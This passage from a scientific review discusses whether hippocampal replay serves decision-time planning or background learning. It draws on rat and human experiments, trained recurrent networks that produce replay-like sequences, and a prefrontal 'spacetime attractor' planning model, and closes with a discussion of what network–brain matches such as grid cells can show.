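They therefore recorded from three more rats in the hippocampus and the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in learning the value of actions. While the rats rested after the task, some pairs of cells that had fired together during the task did so again around sharp-wave ripples. The hippocampal-striatal pairs that did this most strongly had tended to fire as the rat approached a place where it expected a reward. Within the striatum, the strongest pairs had tended to fire after a less expected reward.

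The striatal result supports the idea that the resting brain returns to surprising events, but the result across the two regions concerns expected reward rather than error. Roscow and colleagues measured pairs of cells, so their recordings don't show replay in the strict sense of place cells firing in the order of a path.

The evidence fits background planning well, but it comes from rest after the task, so it doesn't show what a rat's replay does just before a choice. It also doesn't test gain and need as a whole. Prediction error resembles gain because both are large when the agent learns something new, but an error can be large without changing any choice and, unlike need, doesn't depend on how soon the animal will return.

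### Separate signatures in people

In the rat experiments, replay that guides the next choice is hard to separate from replay that trains later behaviour, because both can occur during the same pause. Wimmer and colleagues found signs of both functions in one human experiment by comparing replay before a choice with replay after its outcome.

Twenty-four people learned two imaginary worlds. Each world had two paths, each a sequence of three pictures ending in a reward of 0 to 9 points. The rewards changed gradually, so people had to keep track of which path was better. Each world also had two starting screens, which showed different symbols but led to the same two paths.

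The two starting screens made planning useful on some trials and unnecessary on others. If a person saw the same screen as on their last visit to that world, they could repeat a choice that had earned a high reward. If they saw the other screen, they had to work out which symbol now led to the good path. The two worlds alternated at random, so people couldn't easily prepare for a particular screen.

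Wimmer and colleagues recorded brain activity with MEG and trained a decoder to recognise the response to each picture. They then measured how reliably activity for one picture on a path preceded activity for the next. Before a choice, activity for the pictures recurred in forward order, with about 70 milliseconds between pictures. This pattern was stronger when the starting screen had changed (P = 0.0004), but only for the paths in the current world.

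After people saw their reward, replayed sequences also ran backwards, with successive states about 40 milliseconds apart. Replay was then stronger for paths that people had visited less often recently. Because no choice was imminent, Wimmer and colleagues interpret this as protecting memories from being overwritten by newer ones. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern in rats, whose replay favoured arms they had visited less recently.

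The timing supports the idea that replay has more than one function. But the measure of replay before a choice combined both paths in the current world, so it shows that people replayed more when planning was useful but doesn't show that replay determined which path they took. MEG also records from outside the head and can't identify individual place cells, so the link to hippocampal replay in rats is indirect.

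People may also prepare for tasks that nobody has yet asked them to do. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) proposes an algorithm that replays experience from one task and then simulates another task the person could have pursued at the time. In a small grid-world, the algorithm predicted people's later behaviour on the unpursued task better than traditional planning methods did, even when people hadn't known that the task would come up. This is behavioural evidence for background planning, in which people learn a solution before they need it, but it doesn't identify the brain activity that produces the learning.

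A model can learn to control simulation in background planning too. In *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning*, by Spens, Burgess and Behrens, a controller learns how to train another agent during simulated sleep so that the agent earns more reward when awake. The Jensen 2024 model also learns from reward when to simulate, but it uses the result immediately. So even strong evidence that the brain has learned when to replay would not show that replay guides the next choice.

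### What counts as planning

Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* uses "offline planning" to mean learning from replayed experience, as computer scientists do when naming such algorithms. In the gain-and-need theory, planning also means learning values from remembered experience. *Awake replay*, however, contrasts the view that replay supports planning with the view that it supports learning and consolidation. The title of a 2026 review by Mattar and Daw, *Planning in the Brain: It's Not What You Think It Is*, suggests that the word's meaning is still disputed.

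While in its cage, the corridor agent replays the blocked route, and the next day it turns right. Under the broad definition of planning, it has planned the next day's route. Under the narrow definition, it has learned from a simulated experience and no longer needs to plan when it faces the choice. What the agent did and when is the same under both definitions, so no recording could show which one is right.

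If planning includes all such learning, many findings against the planning interpretation, such as Roscow and colleagues' results, become evidence for another kind of planning. But the planning interpretation of replay makes a narrower claim, that replay guides the animal's next choice. Gillespie and colleagues' results bear on that claim whatever one calls the alternative.

Experiments have yet to settle whether a local forward replay changes the choice that follows it. The gain-and-need theory allows for this. When a rat is about to leave a square, its need for that square is high, and a replay may update the square's stored values before the rat chooses. The theory therefore includes decision-time planning as a special case.

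The theories also differ in how long the effect of a replay should last. Jensen and colleagues propose that replay changes prefrontal activity, and this change need not outlast the decision. If replay instead changes a stored value, probably in connections between the cortex and the striatum, the effect persists until something else changes that value. The two kinds of change could therefore produce the same next step but different behaviour the following day.

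### When an animal needs to plan

Defenders of the planning interpretation can accept nearly all the evidence for training. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, which proposes a mechanism for planning in familiar surroundings, treats background learning from replay as complementary to planning at the moment of choice. A stored policy allows quick decisions while the best actions stay the same. When a route closes or the goal moves, the animal may do better by working out a new route on the spot. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues likewise found support for a role for replay in both maintaining memories and making decisions.

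There is also a computational reason to expect both functions. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hippocampus produces new sequences from a learned model of hidden causes in the world. The brain can use these sequences to consider possible futures and as training data when it has no new experience. A brain with such a model would have little reason to restrict it to one of these uses.

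Differences between the tasks might explain much of the conflict between the rat experiments. In the maze that Jensen and colleagues reanalysed, both the barriers and the Home well changed between sessions, so a rat couldn't rely on an old route. In Gillespie and colleagues' maze, only the rewarded arm changed, and a rat that remembered the current arm could go straight to it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that many earlier studies favouring memory storage used simple tasks in which the animals may not have needed to plan, and that studies favouring planning usually lacked the distant or rarely chosen options that would have revealed other kinds of replay.

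However, the difference between tasks doesn't explain everything. Pfeiffer describes an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which rats alternated between two paths. Once the rats were choosing correctly more than 85% of the time, their forward replays just before a choice depicted the correct path more often than the wrong one. The rats had largely mastered this simple task, so they should have had little need to plan. Either rats sometimes replay a choice they have already made, or they keep planning when they hardly need to.

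The claim that replay serves both functions is also too easy to defend if researchers decide afterwards which function each replay served. Jensen and colleagues' account lets them make a prediction beforehand, because it specifies when simulation is worth the time. Researchers could train rats in a maze whose barriers stay in place for weeks, then move the barriers every day. If differences in the need to plan explain the conflicting results, the link between a rat's replays and its next choice should weaken as the rat learns the fixed maze and strengthen again when the barriers start to move.

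## Trained networks that replay without planning, and one that plans without replay

Most researchers assume that replay is useful, either for guiding the next choice or for training later behaviour. Pfeiffer's review left open the possibility that it is a side effect of how hippocampal neurons are connected. Several artificial networks make this more plausible, because they produce replay-like sequences without being trained to replay, plan or choose an action.

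### Wandering over a learned map

Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to do path integration, which means tracking position by adding up movements. As a simulated animal wandered around an arena, the network received only the animal's velocity at each step and had to output the activity of a set of simulated place cells. The researchers could then estimate the animal's position by averaging the place-field centres of the most active cells. The network didn't control the movements or receive any reward, so it had no route to plan.

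During training, the network's units also received random noise at every step. To imitate rest, Krishna and colleagues set the velocity to zero, doubled the variance of the noise and let the trained network run. The decoded position moved smoothly around the arena, through much the same places as during the task.

Their explanation is that the network had learned to correct its own noise. At each step it has to update its activity for the latest movement and also cancel the noise from the step before. It can't observe the noise separately, because its activity is a mixture of noise and the correct pattern. But some patterns are common during tracking and others never occur, so the best correction moves the activity towards more common patterns. Krishna and colleagues derive the following approximately optimal update:

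$$\Delta r=\underbrace{\sigma^2\,\nabla_r\log p(r)\,\Delta t}_{\text{noise correction}}+\underbrace{D^{\dagger}\,\Delta f(s)}_{\text{movement}}+\underbrace{\sigma\eta}_{\text{new noise}}$$

Here $r$ is the network's activity, $p(r)$ is how common each pattern is during tracking, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. $\Delta f(s)$ is the change in place-cell activity that the movement requires, and $D^{\dagger}$ converts it into a change in $r$.

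If a single unit's correct activity varies around 0 with a variance of 3 and noise adds a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. On average, a quarter of any deviation from 0 is then noise, so the best correction when the activity is 2 is −0.5. The formula gives the same answer, because the slope of $\log p$ at 2 is −2/4 and the noise variance is 1.

At rest the movement term disappears, leaving the correction and the noise. The noise pushes the activity in random directions. If a push leads to a pattern that matches no place in the arena, the correction reverses it. The correction barely opposes a push from the pattern for one place towards the pattern for its neighbour, because both patterns are common. The activity therefore drifts from place to place across the map the network has learned, and the positions decoded from it form a path.

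Statisticians call this combination of correction and noise Langevin sampling, which visits states in proportion to their probability. The proportions are exact only if the noise variance doubles at rest. With the original noise, the correction would be too strong, and a pattern twice as common as another during tracking would be four times as common at rest. But in practice, the networks behaved similarly at rest with and without the extra noise.

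If the theory is right, changing where the animal goes during training should change the positions decoded from the network at rest. Krishna and colleagues tested this by confining the simulated animal to a ring in the middle of the arena. The positions decoded at rest also stayed within the ring. In networks trained on the whole arena, the resting positions covered it somewhat less evenly than the waking ones, but the two distributions were close. They found similar results with a continuous-time version of gated recurrent units, the kind of unit in the Jensen 2024 model.

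Noise can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained and run without it also returned to the right places at rest, though each path covered less of the arena. When Krishna and colleagues added noise only at rest, the decoded position jumped erratically. So learning the task seems to be enough for the network to revisit familiar patterns, and learning it with noise makes the resting paths smooth and wide-ranging.

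### How much this resembles recorded replay

Krishna and colleagues compared their networks' resting activity with the same networks' waking activity, not with neural recordings. Their theory predicts which places the resting activity will represent, but not in what order. They also trained networks to track the head direction of an animal that mostly turned counter-clockwise. At rest, the decoded direction partly kept this bias but sometimes reversed, and the theory doesn't explain why any of the bias remained.

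In 2019, Stella and colleagues found replays that were random walks, paths without a preferred direction, in animals that had explored an open arena at random. But a random walk poorly describes the replays that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded, which tended to end at the home well.

Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay*, point out that the theory's original proof assumes the animal's chance of being in each place stays the same over time. This is reasonable for aimless wandering but not for trips to a goal, where the animal is near the start early on and near the goal later. They show that even for a simple random walk that drifts towards a target, the right correction changes from moment to moment and is hard for a network to estimate.

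Replay is also much faster than walking, and Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues knew of no earlier trained recurrent network that reproduced this. (Rollouts in the Jensen 2024 model are fast only because the researchers set their duration.) Their solution is to give the activity momentum:

$$\dot r=v,\qquad \dot v=\nabla_r\log p(r)-\gamma v+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\eta$$

The noise and the correction now change the activity's velocity $v$, which fades at a rate set by the friction $\gamma$. In the original theory, successive pushes often cancel out, so the activity keeps doubling back. With momentum, it continues in roughly the same direction for a while and covers more distance in the same time. The modified networks replayed paths faster, including paths through a T-shaped maze. This shows that a noisy network can produce fast replay, but the researchers added momentum for that purpose, so the speed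 was not a by-product of learning the task.

### Predicting several steps ahead

In *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay*, Daniel Levenstein and colleagues used a task closer to what an animal experiences. An agent moves around a grid with grey walls and coloured floor tiles and sees only the 7 by 7 block of tiles in front of it. The network receives the current view and the agent's action and must predict what the agent will see.

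Every form of prediction the researchers tried produced units that fired in particular places, but replay appeared only in networks that had recurrent connections, received the agent's head direction as input, and predicted a sequence of several future views. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview *Replaying the past, predicting the future* (2025), Levenstein recalled that the group had been stuck for quite a while with a network that developed place cells but did not replay until they trained it on sequences.

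A likely reason is that the current view already reveals most of the next one, so a network that sees every view can predict the next without keeping close track of its position. If it must predict several steps without seeing anything new, it has to update its position by itself, as it must at rest. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues describe a related method, which is to blank out the input on most steps during training. Levenstein and colleagues found that this made replay more coherent and the network's internal map more like the real layout.

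The networks that replayed had formed a *continuous attractor*, a set of stable activity patterns arranged like the places they represent. Activity can slide from the pattern for one place to the pattern for the next, but it returns to the set if disturbed. The same kind of structure keeps activity in Krishna's networks on their map.

Levenstein's networks resemble the hippocampus in more ways than Krishna's do. At rest, they produced paths that had statistics like those of waking movement, returned to places the agent had recently been, and included routes it had never taken. The researchers could also steer these paths with an artificial head-direction signal, and in principle another brain region could use such a signal to direct a replay towards a goal. But the signal has to come from outside the network, which only predicts the results of actions it is given. The network also didn't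 learn while at rest, so its replays affected neither the next choice nor later behaviour.

Replay may not always require predicting several steps ahead. *Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation* (2024) describes a model of several hippocampal regions that also displays replay, though one region learns to predict only its next input. The conditions that Levenstein and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their kind of network and task.

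### Sequences from the wiring of CA3

The units in these networks are highly simplified. In *Hippocampal sharp wave-ripples and the associated sequence replay*, Ecker, Bagi and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic model of CA3, a part of the hippocampus where the main excitatory neurons, called pyramidal cells, have many connections with one another. The model has 8,000 pyramidal cells and 150 inhibitory cells, about as many as a slice of mouse CA3 0.6 millimetres thick.

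Ecker and colleagues made half of the model's pyramidal cells fire like place cells during simulated runs in one direction along a three-metre track, rather than training the model to perform a task. A connection between two pyramidal cells grew stronger whenever they fired close together in time, whichever fired first, so the strongest connections linked cells with neighbouring place fields. Experimenters had measured this symmetric learning rule in slices of real CA3.

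The researchers then fixed the connections and gave the cells only random input. The network produced bursts of activity accompanied by ripples. During these bursts, the cells fired in the order of the track, sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards.

The sequences depend on adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to become less excitable after firing. Cells with neighbouring fields excite one another, while the inhibitory cells limit total activity, so only one cluster of neighbouring cells is strongly active at a time. The activity would stay in place without adaptation, but as the active cells become less excitable, it moves to their neighbours. It then continues in the same direction because the cells it has just left are still less excitable.

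Ecker and colleagues tested this explanation by changing parts of the model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Replay in both directions |
| Learning rule that depends on which cell fires first | Forward replay only |
| Strongest 3% of connections set to one value, the rest to another | Replay in both directions |
| Connections shuffled among target cells | No replay and no bursts |
| No adaptation in the pyramidal cells | Activity stays in one place |

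Replay depends mostly on which cells are strongly connected. Shuffling the connections abolished replay even though it kept every strength the same, while replacing thousands of different strengths with just two values had little effect.

In the model's replay, the distances between successive decoded positions varied widely, as in recordings from rats. After the model had learned two tracks, each burst replayed one or the other, which could help explain why Karlsson and Frank's rats replayed a track they were no longer on.

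Ecker and colleagues could also choose where a replay started by briefly stimulating 100 cells with overlapping place fields. If a rat's present location provides a similar cue, replay will tend to start from where the rat stands. At the end of a track, such a replay can only move toward the other end, which reverses the run the rat has just finished and matches the run it is about to start. Planning isn't needed to explain either the reverse or the forward replay. But the model doesn't explain Diba and Buzsáki's finding that forward replay is more common before a run and reverse replay after one, since the rat may be standing in the same spot both times.

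Training can produce a similar pattern of connections. In *Balancing Stability and Flow in Hippocampal Networks*, Wagner, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that recurrent networks trained on prediction tasks develop mostly symmetric connections, in which two units influence each other equally, plus a weaker component that differs between the two directions. The symmetric part keeps activity in stable patterns, and the other part moves it along, as adaptation does in the CA3 model.

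### What these networks leave out

None of these networks has a goal, so they can't explain why rats' replays favoured a home well whose location changed every day. Pfeiffer and Foster found that time spent at a well did not explain this bias, so replaying the most visited places more often would not reproduce it.

One could add a goal to the CA3 model by making the cells that represent it more excitable. But the cue in the existing simulations determines where a replay starts, and Pfeiffer and Foster's result concerns where replays end. In a modified model, the extra excitation at the goal would have to attract sequences that begin elsewhere. Even then, something outside the model would have to identify the goal.

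Moving barriers are another difficulty, because the replays in Widloski and Foster's rats soon adapted to each new layout. Krishna's networks have fixed weights after training, so they cannot learn that a passage has closed. The CA3 model can change its connections as it explores, but Ecker and colleagues tested it only on tracks.

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* lists other ways in which recorded replay departs from recent experience. Replay over-represents salient events, often runs backwards when an animal receives a reward, and sometimes avoids paths the animal has just taken. Adaptation, which makes recently active cells harder to excite, might explain some of the avoidance. Networks that never receive rewards have no obvious counterpart to the effect of reward.

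These models can therefore explain why the hippocampus would produce orderly sequences at rest, and some can explain why those sequences include routes the animal has never taken. They don't explain why replay changes with the animal's current goal, which is the main evidence for the planning interpretation. They also don't rule out that the brain uses such sequences. Krishna and colleagues suggest that activity that arises as a by-product of learning a task could still support other computations.

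### A network that represents every future step at once

A network can also plan without producing a sequence. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, which eLife published with its reviews in March 2026, describes a *spacetime attractor*. Kristopher Jensen, the first author of the paper on the Jensen 2024 model, wrote it with a new group of co-authors, and the new theory works quite differently from that model.

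The spacetime attractor extends an idea about how the brain tracks head direction. Each cell in the head-direction system prefers one direction. Cells with similar preferences excite one another and the rest inhibit one another, so the activity settles on a single direction even when the input is noisy. In the spacetime attractor, the activity settles on a whole path.

Each neuron represents being in a particular square after a particular number of steps. One group represents the agent's present location, the next its location after one step, and so on. With 16 squares and six future steps, this takes 16 × 7 = 112 neurons. Two neurons excite each other if their squares are neighbours in the maze and their times are one step apart, so the connections between successive groups copy the maze's layout. Neurons for different squares at the same time inhibit each other, because the agent can't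 be in two places at once.

The group for the present receives the agent's location as input. Each future group receives input about the reward that will be available in each square at that time. If someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four, the neurons for two hours ahead receive reward input for the restaurant, and the neurons for four hours ahead receive it for the cinema. The network then has to find a path that reaches the restaurant and the cinema at the right times.

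As a simplified example, suppose the agent is at a fork and can go left twice or right twice. The left route ends in a reward, which gives its final square twice as much support as the final square on the right. In each group, the activity for left and right adds up to 1 and starts at 0.5 each. The reward first shifts the two-step group to 2/3 for left and 1/3 for right. Because neighbouring squares excite each other, the one-step group shifts to the same proportions. It then passes this 2 to 1 advantage back to the two-step group, where the reward doubles it to 4 to 1, giving 4/5 for left. The next round gives 8/9, and both groups soon represent the left route almost exclusively.

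The agent then moves to the square that is active in the one-step group. After the move, every part of the plan shifts one group closer to the present, so the agent doesn't have to work out the remaining steps from scratch.

This is decision-time planning without rollouts. An agent that uses rollouts to compare two routes has to simulate them one at a time. In the spacetime attractor, the connections between each pair of successive groups encode the maze's layout, and all the routes compete at once. A decoder would show every square of the chosen path active at the same time, whereas place cells fire one after another in a replay.

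### Does training produce the same solution?

The team first built the spacetime attractor by hand, so its success shows only that the design works. To test whether training would produce a similar solution, they trained recurrent networks of 800 units on a task in a 4 by 4 maze. Every square had a random reward between −1 and 1 at every step, and the agent had six moves to collect as much reward as possible. The best path might pass through a poor square to reach a much better one at the right moment.

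The researchers trained five networks, each in a different maze, to copy the actions of an optimal agent, with a penalty for large weights and high activity. Each network received its location and the full table of future rewards before it could move. The researchers then removed the table, so the network had to keep either the rewards or a plan in memory. The networks had no rollout action and no separate world model.

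By the end of the planning period, the researchers could decode the agent's location at each future step. The decoders also worked for starting squares left out of their training, which means the network represented future locations in a general way rather than memorising a code for each starting square. The conveyor belt also appeared in this network, since a decoder trained to read the location two steps ahead at one moment also worked at other moments.

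To find out whether the weights contained a map of the maze, the team identified the directions in the network's activity that represented each square at each future step. They then measured how strongly these directions influenced one another. The influence between successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the network's own maze, compared with 0.72 for control mazes. (They left out the connections from the present to the first step, where training on legal moves might have produced the match by itself.)

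A good deal of similarity to the wrong mazes is unavoidable, which helps explain the seemingly high figure of 0.72. A 4 by 4 grid has 120 pairs of squares, and at most 32 of these can be neighbours, even if the edges wrap around. Any two mazes therefore agree on at least 88 pairs. A network that had learned only the general shape of the grid could match every maze fairly well, so the evidence that a network learned its own maze is the difference between 0.72 and 0.91.

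The team also disturbed the activity of the trained networks to test whether they settled on whole paths, as an attractor would. The maze had two good routes to the same square. Each step along one earned 1.0, while the first three steps along the other earned 0.7 before the routes joined. The network settled on the better route. A weak push towards a square on the other route had little effect, but a strong push made the network switch to that entire route, including steps the researchers had not directly stimulated. Equally strong pushes in random directions had little effect. When the push ended, the network returned to the better route, whereas the handmade version could remain on the worse one.

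The whole path switched, which is good evidence that the representations of different steps constrain one another. If the network had stored each future location separately, perturbing the representation of one should not have changed the others.

Such plans don't appear in every trained network. Networks trained to reach either a fixed goal or a moving one did not reliably learn a separate representation of each future step. They performed well on their own tasks with smaller weights, but failed when rewards varied across both squares and steps. Networks with fewer than about 300 units could not learn that harder task. Ansari's agents without rollouts only had to reach a fixed goal, so there is little reason to assume they had learned a spacetime attractor.

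### The reviewers' objections

The eLife assessment called the study important and the evidence for most of its claims solid, but the reviewers questioned how much planning the network does and whether it is really an attractor. (Timothy Behrens, one of the co-authors, is the journal's editor-in-chief.)

The network receives every future reward as an input. Both reviewers asked where a brain would get this information, and one suspected that it already contains most of the plan. The network still has to work out the path, because the best square at one step may be unreachable from the best square at the previous step. The trained networks' choices also followed the total reward along a path more closely than the immediate reward, so they did more than pick the best adjacent square. But finding out where and when rewards will be available is a large part of many real planning problems. The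 Jensen 2024 agent at least has to find its goal by searching.

The reviewers also pointed out that the tasks are short, with six steps in a maze of 16 squares, so it is unclear whether the network would still settle on a good path with many more steps and branches. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a plan of 50 steps in a maze of 100 squares would need 5,100 neurons in the simplest version. The team suggests stacking several attractors, one to make a rough plan and another to fill in the details. How a network would learn the rough version is unsolved.

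It is also uncertain whether the trained network is an attractor in the strict sense, meaning that its own connections sustain the pattern over a long time. One reviewer thought the simulations were too short to tell, given how slowly each unit responds. The activity does have some time to settle, since the planning period lasts for 50 to 70 updates, or 10 to 14 times the response time of a single unit, and the perturbation test extends it further. The other reviewer asked whether the path would survive without continued input, which the team had not shown explicitly.

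Another criticism is that the spacetime attractor's advantage over simpler algorithms comes largely from representing time explicitly, which many other planning methods could also do. It beat two standard methods on tasks with changing rewards, but those methods stored one value for each square, regardless of time. The team accepts that giving them a separate value for each square at each step would remove much of the difference.

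Even if the network turns out not to be a true attractor, it still differs from replay because it chooses good first moves in a task that requires looking ahead without simulating one step after another. Bush and colleagues reported a related result in 2025. They found that a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, formed plans without being given a rollout action.

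### Working alongside replay

Jensen and the new co-authors see the spacetime attractor as working alongside hippocampal sequences. They think it allows quick planning in familiar surroundings, where the prefrontal cortex has already learned the layout. In a new place, an animal would have to search possible routes one at a time, which is slower. The attractor could help by supplying promising routes for the hippocampus to replay, and the result of each replay could then change the prefrontal plan, as in the Jensen 2024 model.

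Surroundings can be partly familiar and partly new. The team also trained networks on a different maze in every trial and gave them the wall positions as input. These networks planned nearly as well as those trained in a single maze. They represented future moves between squares instead of future locations, and a wall suppressed the moves it blocked. Such a network could plan around a new barrier immediately, without changing its weights or running a replay, if it had already learned which squares could be neighbours.

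Replay might also help to build the attractor. The same layout has to be present between every pair of successive groups, and learning each copy separately from experience would be slow. The team suggests that the hippocampus could store routes and replay them to the prefrontal cortex during rest, which would train all the copies from the same data. Learning to plan would then require replay, even though making a choice would not.

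The theory draws on recordings from mice and monkeys in which separate groups of prefrontal neurons simultaneously represented successive steps of a memorised sequence. The team planned experiments to test whether such neurons also work out new routes, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025). The artificial networks show only that trained networks can produce replay-like sequences without planning, and can plan without such sequences.

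## What a match between a trained network and the brain can show

The two sides disagree first about how much a resemblance between a network and the brain proves. Rollouts in the Jensen 2024 model look like local forward replays, but networks without goals or planning also produce replay-like paths. A shared feature supports a theory only to the extent that the feature would be unlikely if the theory were false. Some features of the rollouts were bound to match those of replay because the researchers built them into the model.

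### Where each feature comes from

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that "rollouts phenomenologically resembled hippocampal forward replays by design", and that they left the agent to learn when, how and how much to use them. The replay-like features therefore have different origins:

| Feature of the rollouts | Origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They run forwards | Built in | The program imagines one action after another |
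| They start at the agent's position | Built in | The program copies the agent's present location |
| They occur only when the agent is still | Built in | Simulating and stepping are alternative actions |
| They are much faster than movement | Built in | The researchers set the duration at 120 milliseconds |
| They tend to reach the goal | Follows from the design | The agent samples a policy that usually leads there |
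| They seldom cross walls | Follows from the design | The world model predicts the next square accurately |
| They are more frequent far from the goal and early in a trial | Learned | Simulating there earned more reward |
| Their outcome changes the next move | Learned | The network had to find a use for the feedback |

The goal bias and wall avoidance also depend on training, since an untrained agent has neither a good policy nor an accurate world model. But any agent that had learned the maze and simulated its own behaviour would show both effects.

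Jensen and colleagues counted only rat replays that began at the animal's true position while it was nearly still. The model's rollouts share both features, but this match is not a finding, because the rat replays were selected for them. The selection was reasonable, since the aim was to learn whether replays of this kind do what rollouts do. It also left out remote and reverse replays, which the model doesn't produce. Jensen and colleagues suggest that these could help with planning too, since searching backwards from a goal takes less work when more paths branch out from the start than from the goal. Their agent doesn't search backwards, so it provides no evidence for or against this idea.

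The features the network learned are more informative than those built into it, because training could have turned out differently. The two learned features are when the agent performs rollouts and how it uses them, and neither has a clear counterpart in the rat data. The timing of the agent's rollouts resembles the timing of human pauses, but nobody recorded replay during those pauses, and the rats did not wait longer when they had further to go. The agent's use of its rollouts may correspond to the link between a rat's replays and its next step, but the researchers had no access to the rat's policy.

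### Would other theories predict the same findings?

Jensen and colleagues reported four findings about replay in rats, all of which fit their theory. The less one would expect these findings if replay instead maintained memories or trained stored values, the more they favour the theory.

The rats had never walked through a barrier, so replays that repeat recent experience would avoid the barriers too. The gain-and-need theory also predicts this, because its agent replays steps it has taken. Wall avoidance is therefore evidence that replay tracks the current layout, which is consistent with any of these theories.

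The preference for Home has a similar problem. A typical session had about 40 Home trials and 40 random ones, so the rat received about 40 rewards at Home and about five at each of the other eight wells. If replay favours places where the rat has often been rewarded, as Gillespie and colleagues propose, Home should appear in replay more often than any other well.

The random trials don't control for this. A rat about to start a random trial is at Home, and the well that will fill next has no more reward history than the others. A theory based on past reward therefore predicts no preference for that well, and so does the planning interpretation. To separate the two, the animal's next goal has to differ from the place where it has been rewarded most. This happened in Gillespie and colleagues' maze after each change of goal, and the rats' replays favoured the old goal.

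Successful replays also matched the rat's next step more often than the comparison replays did, but a rat that had already decided to go Home would show the same match. The agent shows a small version of this effect. Even before a rollout had changed anything, the agent was slightly more likely to take the rollout's first action if the rollout was going to succeed. The gain-and-need theory also predicts the match because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, local forward replays should have high need and high gain.

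The remaining finding, that successive replays in a pause became more successful, is harder to explain with the other theories. If replay maintains memories, there is no obvious reason for success to rise, unless replays at first avoid the path the rat has just taken. If replay trains values, the prediction is unclear, because a replay that quickly changed stored values could improve the next one, but replaying the same route again would also bring less benefit. This finding best distinguishes the theories, but it has the weakest statistical support, and a tendency to stop replaying after a success could produce it.

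A short calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose someone considers planning and memory maintenance equally likely, and that a finding has a probability of 0.9 if replay is planning and 0.8 if it maintains memories. The ratio of these two probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, tells the person how to change the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{planning}\mid\text{finding})}{P(\text{memory}\mid\text{finding})}=\frac{P(\text{planning})}{P(\text{memory})}\times\frac{P(\text{finding}\mid\text{planning})}{P(\text{finding}\mid\text{memory})}=1\times\frac{0.9}{0.8}=1.125$$

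The probability of the planning hypothesis rises from 50% to 53%. Three such findings would raise it to 59% if they were independent, but findings from the same replays are not. A single finding with a probability of 0.6 under planning and 0.2 under memory maintenance would raise it from 50% to 75%. If stopping after a success could also produce that finding, making its probability under memory maintenance 0.4, the planning hypothesis would rise only to 60%. A feature that the researchers built in is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it leaves the figure at 50%.

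The P values in the rat analysis don't measure this. Low values are good evidence that the findings didn't arise by chance, but the competing theories don't attribute them to chance either.

### The precedent of grid cells

Neuroscientists have already argued at length about this kind of evidence in the case of grid cells, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that provides input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places in an arena, and these places lie at the corners of a grid of equilateral triangles. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, the cells' firing patterns have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position.

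In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed units with firing patterns roughly like those of grid cells. This suggested that grid cells are the natural way to keep track of one's position, and that training a network on a task can reveal what a brain region is for.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how readily grid cells emerge in networks trained to track position. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of network, the response function of its units, the training method and the form in which the network reported its position. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most of the networks learned to track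 position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid cells.

Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on the form of their output. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop them, and neither did networks trained to output the activity of simulated place cells with a simple bump-shaped field. Grid cells appeared when each output had to have a peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and then only for a narrow range of shapes.

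A target of this shape already contains a preferred spacing. In one dimension, take a narrow bump with height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, and subtract a wider bump with height $\alpha_I$ and width $\sigma_I$. Up to a constant, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency $k$ in the resulting shape is

$$\tilde f(k)=\alpha_E\sigma_E\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-\alpha_I\sigma_I\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

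If the narrow bump has height 1 and width 1, and the wide one has height 0.5 and width 2, the strength is 0 at $k=0$, 0.47 at $k=1$ and 0.14 at $k=2$. It peaks just below $k=1$, at a wavelength of about 6.5, so training a network to reproduce such targets favors patterns that repeat at about that distance. Without the wide bump, the strength is greatest at $k=0$, which corresponds to no pattern.

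In the trained networks, the grid spacing likewise depended on the width the researchers chose for the targets. Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and many have more than one field. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets these properties, the networks still tracked position accurately but had no grid cells. Even suitable targets did not always produce good grids. In one search of 1,086 runs, only one run produced better grids than the standard target, and two others with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

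Schaeffer and colleagues argue that networks trained for different purposes can end up with the same activity, so a match with the brain doesn't reveal the brain's purpose. They add that a single purpose can have many solutions, so a network trained for the right purpose needn't match the brain.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) make the opposing case in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They trained three quite different kinds of network, and all three developed hexagonal grids when the target outputs had an inhibitory surround and activity or connections could not be negative. They regard these constraints as simple and biologically plausible, and report that the trained networks fit neural responses better than models designed by hand. However, one of the three networks received only place-cell activity as input and did not track position,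 so path integration can't be necessary for the hexagonal pattern.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues argued in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that researchers insert the grid pattern by means unrelated to path integration. They concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that biological grid cells probably originate differently from those in trained networks.

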